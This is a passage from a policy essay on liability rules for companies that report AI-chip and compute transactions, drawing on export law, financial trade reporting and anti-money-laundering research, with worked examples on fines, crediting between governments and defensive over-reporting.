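Other scholars have used his framework to argue against liability. In *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?*, Partnoy recounts arguments against imposing it on lawyers and on the banks that sell new shares, and the view that auditors' reputations give them enough reason to be honest. He replies that a rational firm will certify something false if it gains more from the fee than it expects to lose in reputation. This reply is even stronger for compute reports because governments would keep them confidential, so few customers would learn that a reporter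 was unreliable. Some customers might even prefer an unreliable reporter.

Partnoy also criticises due-care defences, arguing that firms spend money on whatever will help them win the defence, and then both sides spend more arguing about whether the firms were careful. A compute law could reduce that waste by listing the required checks in advance, though smugglers would then also know which checks they have to pass.

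### What "knowledge" means

American export law uses more than one standard of liability. In a civil case, BIS doesn't have to prove what a company knew if the company shipped chips without a licence required for the destination, or made a false statement in an export filing. The November rule's control on data centres, however, applies only if the supplier has "knowledge" of the forbidden use, and Morrison Foerster says the supplier must have that knowledge at the time of the transaction.

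Knowledge here includes being aware that something is highly probable, which is broader than the everyday meaning. Officials can infer that awareness if a company ignored facts it had or deliberately avoided finding out. If a company sees a warning sign, or "red flag", and its questions don't settle the doubt, it should stop the transaction or apply for a licence.

Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* describes how such signs accumulate. In August 2025, US prosecutors accused two people of using a Californian company, ALX Solutions, to send AI chips to China. The pair had formed the company 20 days after BIS began requiring licences for the chips. According to the complaint, the company named freight forwarders as the final users, sold to companies with no apparent means of running the chips, and took payments from firms that weren't receiving any goods.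 Each of these could have an innocent explanation, but a bank or forwarder that noticed all of them and asked no questions would find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

Liability after a resale depends on what each company knew and when. Suppose the server builder in the running example checks the distributor properly and ships 125 servers in January, and the distributor sends 25 of them to China in March. The builder isn't liable for the diversion. If someone in China asks it to repair one of those servers in June, the builder must refuse, because US rules forbid companies from servicing or otherwise dealing in goods they know were exported illegally. The rules don't generally require the builder to report the request, although the Chip Security Act would require a licensed exporter to do so.

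The distributor is liable for its own resale. Avellar and Grunewald explain that BIS can impose a civil penalty on a foreign company on its own, but a criminal case requires a Department of Justice indictment and usually extradition.

The standard works less well for a reporting duty than for a ban. A company that sees no red flags can accept its customer's word, and its report may then be wrong about the one fact that matters. When BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, CSIS asked whether exporters using its exemption for small orders had to do more than collect a certificate from the buyer. If a reporting law left this open, many companies would collect the certificate and check nothing further.

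### Exporters, forwarders and financial reporters

When an American exporter hires a freight forwarder to file its export data, the exporter remains responsible for the licence and for the facts it supplies. The forwarder is responsible for what it states in the filing. In a "routed" export, which the foreign buyer arranges, the buyer can authorise its American agent in writing to take over the licensing duty. The agent then legally becomes the exporter, but the seller is still responsible for the facts it supplied.

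This division mostly follows who knew what, but BIS can also hold a company liable without showing that it knew about a violation. In 2019 the delivery company FedEx sued the Commerce Department, arguing that it couldn't police the contents of millions of parcels. A federal appeals court ruled against FedEx in 2022, finding that BIS had not clearly exceeded its powers by holding carriers strictly liable for helping others break export rules.

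European financial law contains three further arrangements:

- **Hired help.** A company that must report its derivatives trades can pay someone else to file, but it stays responsible for the reports.
- **Reporting for a small client.** A financial firm that reports a derivatives trade for a small non-financial client as well as itself is normally solely liable for both reports. The client must supply any details the firm couldn't be expected to have, and is responsible for getting them right.
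- **An approved filing firm.** For trades in shares, bonds and similar instruments, the UK's FCA, the Financial Conduct Authority, accepts reports only from the investment firm, a trading venue or an "approved reporting mechanism". The mechanism is liable for failures it causes, while the investment firm must take reasonable steps to check what it files.

The rule for approved filing firms would suit compute best. Under that rule, if a data centre correctly told its filing firm that it had SXM chips but the firm's software reported the slower plug-in version, the firm would be liable. The data centre would be liable too, but only if it had never looked at its own filed reports.

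### How three correct fines become one wrong one

Suppose that careful checking cuts the chance of an error in a record from 2% to 0.5%, and that an error costs society $100,000. Care then prevents an average loss of $1,500 a record:

(0.02 − 0.005) × $100,000 = $1,500

If one government detects every error and fines the intermediary $100,000, the intermediary will spend up to $1,500 on care, which is what care is worth. If three governments each impose that fine for the same error, the intermediary will pay $300,000 per error and so spend up to $4,500 on care. Any spending above $1,500 is wasted, even though each government's fine would be right if it were the only one.

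The intermediary may also refuse the customer. Suppose care costs $1,000 and the intermediary earns $2,000 from the deal before care and fines. If an error brings one $100,000 fine, the remaining 0.5% chance of error adds an expected cost of $500, so the intermediary expects to make $500. If an error brings three such fines, that expected cost rises to $1,500, and the intermediary expects to lose $500. It will then turn down a deal that is worth having even after counting the harm from errors.

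Crediting fines paid in one country against those owed in the others solves this if detection is certain. Once the United States has collected $100,000, Malaysia and Ireland subtract that amount from their own fines and collect nothing, though the three could agree to share the money. This assumes that the three countries' combined harm is $100,000. If each lost $100,000, the total harm would be $300,000 and three fines would be correct.

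Governments miss most errors. A government that detects a quarter of them can keep the average penalty at $100,000 per error by fining $400,000 for each one it detects. If three governments do this independently, they recreate the original problem. Crediting alone doesn't fully fix it, because the chance that at least one of the three detects an error is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, rather than 25%. The fine should also fall to about $173,000, which is $100,000 divided by the unrounded probability.

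| Arrangement | Expected fines per error | Most the intermediary will spend on care |
|---|---|---|
| One state, certain detection, $100,000 fine | $100,000 | $1,500 |
| Three states, certain detection, $100,000 each | $300,000 | $4,500 |
| The same, with full credit | $100,000 | $1,500 |
| Three states, 25% detection each, $100,000 each | $75,000 | $1,125 |
| Three states, 25% detection each, $400,000 each | $300,000 | $4,500 |
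| The same, with full credit | $231,250 | $3,469 |
| Three states, 25% detection each, $173,000 with full credit | $100,000 | $1,500 |

All these figures are based on strict liability. If the intermediary pays only when it was careless, and the law states clearly what care means, three fines do much less damage. The intermediary spends the required $1,000, owes nothing for the errors that remain and keeps the customer. Governments that can't agree on crediting therefore have good reason to prefer a due-care defence. They would still have to agree on what counts as care, or the intermediary would have to meet the strictest of three definitions.

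### Too many reports

Heavy fines for failing to report can also make reports less informative. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) models a bank that pays a fine if it fails to report a money launderer but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Officials see only whether the bank reported a customer, not how suspicious the bank was. Above a certain fine, the bank reports everyone, and officials can no longer tell from its reports which customers are suspicious.

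The same reasoning applies to a cloud provider looking for hidden owners. Suppose that ten of its 1,000 customers secretly have a restricted parent, and that its checks are right 90% of the time. It will suspect nine of those ten and 99 of the other 990. If it reports only the customers it suspects, one report in 12 is correct. If it reports everyone, one in 100 is correct.

The provider has cleared 892 customers, one of them wrongly. If the government has a 10% chance of discovering that customer, leaving any one cleared customer unreported carries a 1 in 8,920 chance of a fine. At $50 a report, reporting them all costs less than risking the fine once the fine exceeds about $446,000. If three governments could each discover and punish the same omission, fines of about $149,000 each would be enough. Takáts notes that American banks feared fines from too many agencies after a state attorney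 prosecuted AmSouth Bank.

Takáts suggests lower fines, fine-free periods for banks with good records, and a fee for each report. In the example, a $50 fee would double the fine at which the provider starts reporting everyone. Takáts also argues that fines should fall as the crime becomes more harmful, because governments then investigate harder and the bank already has more reason to fear a fine.

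Early American data fit the model. Fines rose sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and the annual growth in banks' suspicious activity reports more than doubled after 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999. But many other things changed in those years, including law enforcement's priorities after the September 2001 attacks, so the timing is weak evidence that fines were the cause.

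FinCEN, the US agency that collects these reports, received 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal year 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022, and 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions (*Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2026). The reports are clearly of some use, since almost 12% of the criminal investigations that the tax authority opened that year began with a bank's report, and nearly nine in ten of those began with a suspicious activity report. But we can't tell from this whether investigators would have lost anything with a million fewer reports.

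Jensen, Hansen and Rose (2025), in *Do More Suspicious Transaction Reports Lead to More Convictions for Money Laundering?*, compared 28 European Union countries, using reports from 2006 to 2014 and convictions up to 2016. Countries with more reports had more convictions, but with diminishing returns. Once they controlled for differences between countries and the trend over time, they found no significant relationship. They mention that bank staff talk of "defensive reports", filed to protect the bank. Aziani and Nazzari (2024), in *What Suspicious Transaction Reports Actually Capture*, estimate that about one report in 19 in Italy provides relevant information.

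*Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024) provides good evidence on the other side. It found that Italian banks filed more reports after an inspection, and that some of the additional reports were valuable to investigators. Inspections seem to have made the banks better at screening as well as more anxious. This doesn't refute Takáts, whose model is about fines, but it suggests that a compute authority with money to spend should inspect reporters before it raises their penalties.

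Some of the harm from excessive caution falls on innocent customers. The University of Maryland's *Banks' Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes a study co-led by Peter Reuter. The study found that banks freeze innocent people's accounts without explanation, and it found no evidence that money laundering has fallen since 1989. Cloud providers under similar pressure might refuse to serve new companies, or any company with a Chinese director.

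The United States is trying to relieve some of this pressure. LexBlog's *FinCEN Director's Congressional Testimony Signals a New Era for BSA/AML Compliance* (2026) describes a proposed rule that would stop examiners from treating a bank's operational slips as proof that its whole programme was badly designed. The proposal itself, the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026), cites Congress's wish for officials to give banks more feedback. Compute reporters would also need to know which of their warnings had been useful.

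Needless reports risk hiding important ones only when reporting depends on suspicion. If every seller must report every server, an extra report of an ordinary sale doesn't make the others less useful, because officials expect it and can sort it by computer. A system for reporting compute sales should therefore keep routine records separate from warnings about particular customers, and should be much more cautious about fining companies for failing to send a warning than for failing to file a routine record.

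### What regulators charge for wrong data

The best-documented fines for incorrect routine reports come from British financial markets, where firms must tell the FCA about each trade.

| Firm and year of fine | Wrong, late or missing reports | Fine | Fine per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs International, 2019 | 220.2 million | £34,344,700 | £0.16 |
| UBS, 2019 | 135.8 million | £27,599,400 | £0.20 |
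| Infinox, 2025 | 46,053 | £99,200 | £2.15 |
| Sigma Broking, 2025 | 924,584 | £1,087,300 | £1.18 |

A software fault can last for years. The broker Sigma set up its system incorrectly, and close to 100% of its reports over five years were wrong (FCA, 2025). The FCA found the problem through its own monitoring. Sigma had already paid a £531,600 fine in 2022 for failing to report 56,000 transactions and failing to identify 97 suspicious trades. The FCA cut the second fine, for the incorrect reports, by 30% because Sigma settled early (*Final Notice*, 2025).

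Infinox discovered its missing reports through an outside review but didn't tell the FCA, which then found the gap itself, according to both the regulator and CMS's *FCA*. A firm in that position will report the gap only if it expects to pay noticeably less as a result.

Reporting too much can also be an offence. According to MoneyAge's *Regulator fines Goldman Sachs £34.3m over reporting failures*, 6.6 million of Goldman's errors were reports of transactions it didn't have to report. Penalties for excess reports give firms a reason to be selective without charging a fee for every report.

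These rates would not work well for compute. Brokers report millions of small trades, and most individual mistakes matter little, but a data centre that filed 12 wrong reports a year could conceal US$31 million of hardware and owe only about £14 at Sigma's rate. A compute fine should depend on the harm from the error, so that the fine for a wrong rental price is much smaller than the fine for leaving out 25 servers. It should also treat one wrong software setting as one fault, however many reports it affects. Otherwise, a filing firm that sent the wrong chip model in 500 reports could owe US$50 million at $100,000 per report, even if officials had corrected all 500 with one email.

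### Protection for careful reporters

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it followed stated steps in good faith. The steps for checking the Irish company's ownership might be to search the company register, obtain a signed ownership statement, investigate any warning sign and repeat the check every three months. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) discusses a proposal to give gatekeepers immunity once they have reported a problem, as long as they keep acting in good faith. It is harder for a company to avoid a duty by ignoring a problem when warning signs trigger the duty than when only certainty does.

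Intermediaries shouldn't be able to get this protection by hiring a lenient adviser. Eckstein and Shapira argue in *Compliance Gatekeepers* that companies should get credit for relying on outside experts only if those experts face a real threat of liability, or at least have to be open about their work. If the data centre relies on a filing firm's ownership search, one of them must therefore be liable for a careless search.

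Reporters also need protection from lawsuits by their customers. American law bars customers from suing a bank for reporting them, and EU derivatives law shields a reporter from claims that its report broke a contract or secrecy rule. This protection matters even when reporters act honestly. For example, Takáts mentions that a bank wrongly reported Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader, for money laundering.

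A company that finds and corrects its own mistake before officials ask about it should usually pay no penalty. The time allowed for a correction should depend on the error. A month is reasonable for a wrong price, but a seller should have only a few days to correct a serial number or delivery address, because officials need those to trace missing chips.

A cap on liability protects small firms from ruin but weakens their incentive to take care, and no cap should cover fraud. If the maximum fine in the numerical example were $20,000, the intermediary would spend at most $300 on care that is worth $1,500. Partnoy would instead let a gatekeeper agree in advance to pay a percentage of whatever its client has to pay, perhaps 10%, with a minimum set by law and no due-care defence. A filing firm could accept such terms more easily than unlimited liability, and governments could infer from the percentage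 it chose how much it trusted its own work.

**Insurance.** A reseller with assets of $50,000 can ignore the second half of a $100,000 fine because it would go bankrupt before paying it. Compulsory insurance would make the full amount collectable, and insurers would charge careless reporters more. But full cover would remove much of the reseller's reason to be careful, so the reseller should pay the first part of any claim. Some regulators, such as the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, forbid insurance against their fines. The policy would then have to cover compensation and the cost of correcting records instead.

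The customer usually knows its parent company and its plans better than anyone, so it should be liable for lying about them. The data centre can support this duty in the rental contract. Morrison Foerster recommend terms that let the data centre audit the customer and suspend service, and that require the customer to cooperate with official checks. The data centre could also hold a month's rent (US$1.8 million) as a deposit, which would be worth more than a promise from a company with no other assets.

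If the US government orders a data centre operator to name its customer's parent company and the Chinese government forbids it to comply, the operator will have to break one of the orders, however careful it is. Both governments could agree not to punish an operator that promptly tells them about the conflict, preserves the records and stops expanding the rental until the governments settle the matter. One government can make this offer alone, but it can't protect the operator from the other's penalties. The offer should exclude operators that moved their records abroad to create the conflict.

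### Strict or lenient?

A great advantage of strict liability is that officials don't have to judge how careful a company was in another country. The intermediary knows its own systems, so it can choose the cheapest way to avoid errors, including ways that no regulator has thought of. It also gains nothing by ignoring signs of error. For large deals, the cost is trivial. In the numerical example, a careful data centre that risks one $100,000 fine expects to pay $500 a record, or about 0.03% of a month's rent from the Irish company. Even the risk of three uncredited fines would hardly affect its decision to take the customer.

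Lenient liability makes more sense for facts that the intermediary can't control. Takáts argues that banks are honest informants rather than criminals, so threatening them distorts their reports instead of deterring a crime. A small reseller is also far less able to absorb fines. If it earned 3% on one US$245,000 server, its profit would be about US$7,350, and the cost of taking care plus three possible fines would take US$2,500 of that. Honest resellers might leave the trade, as they might if certification were costly.

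Both arguments can be right about different fields of the same record. After a short correction period, the intermediary should be strictly liable for errors in what it observes itself, such as quantities, serial numbers and hours. It should be liable for errors in facts it has to investigate, such as the parent company, unless it proves it took due care. The customer should be strictly liable for facts that only it knows, such as the declared use, and the intermediary should be liable for those only if it ignored red flags or knew the customer was lying.

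In the running example, the distributor diverts 25 servers and the data centre reports receiving all 125. The data centre would be liable regardless of its motives, and if officials proved collusion, it would lose the protection of any cap and probably its certificate. The server builder would owe nothing because it correctly reported what it sold. A filing firm that passed on the figure of 125 would also owe nothing, unless it had the freight record showing that only 100 had arrived.

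If a Chinese group secretly buys the Irish company, the data centre would be liable under strict liability from its first wrong report after the purchase. Under a knowledge standard, it would be liable only once someone told it or the warning signs became hard to ignore. With a due-care defence, it would not be liable if it had repeated its ownership check on time and reported the purchase within days of finding it. It would still be liable if newspapers had covered the purchase and it noticed only ten months later.

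If the Irish company hid the purchase well and has no money left, nobody pays for the harm. Governments could recover the cost only by fining the data centre, even though it had done everything they asked.
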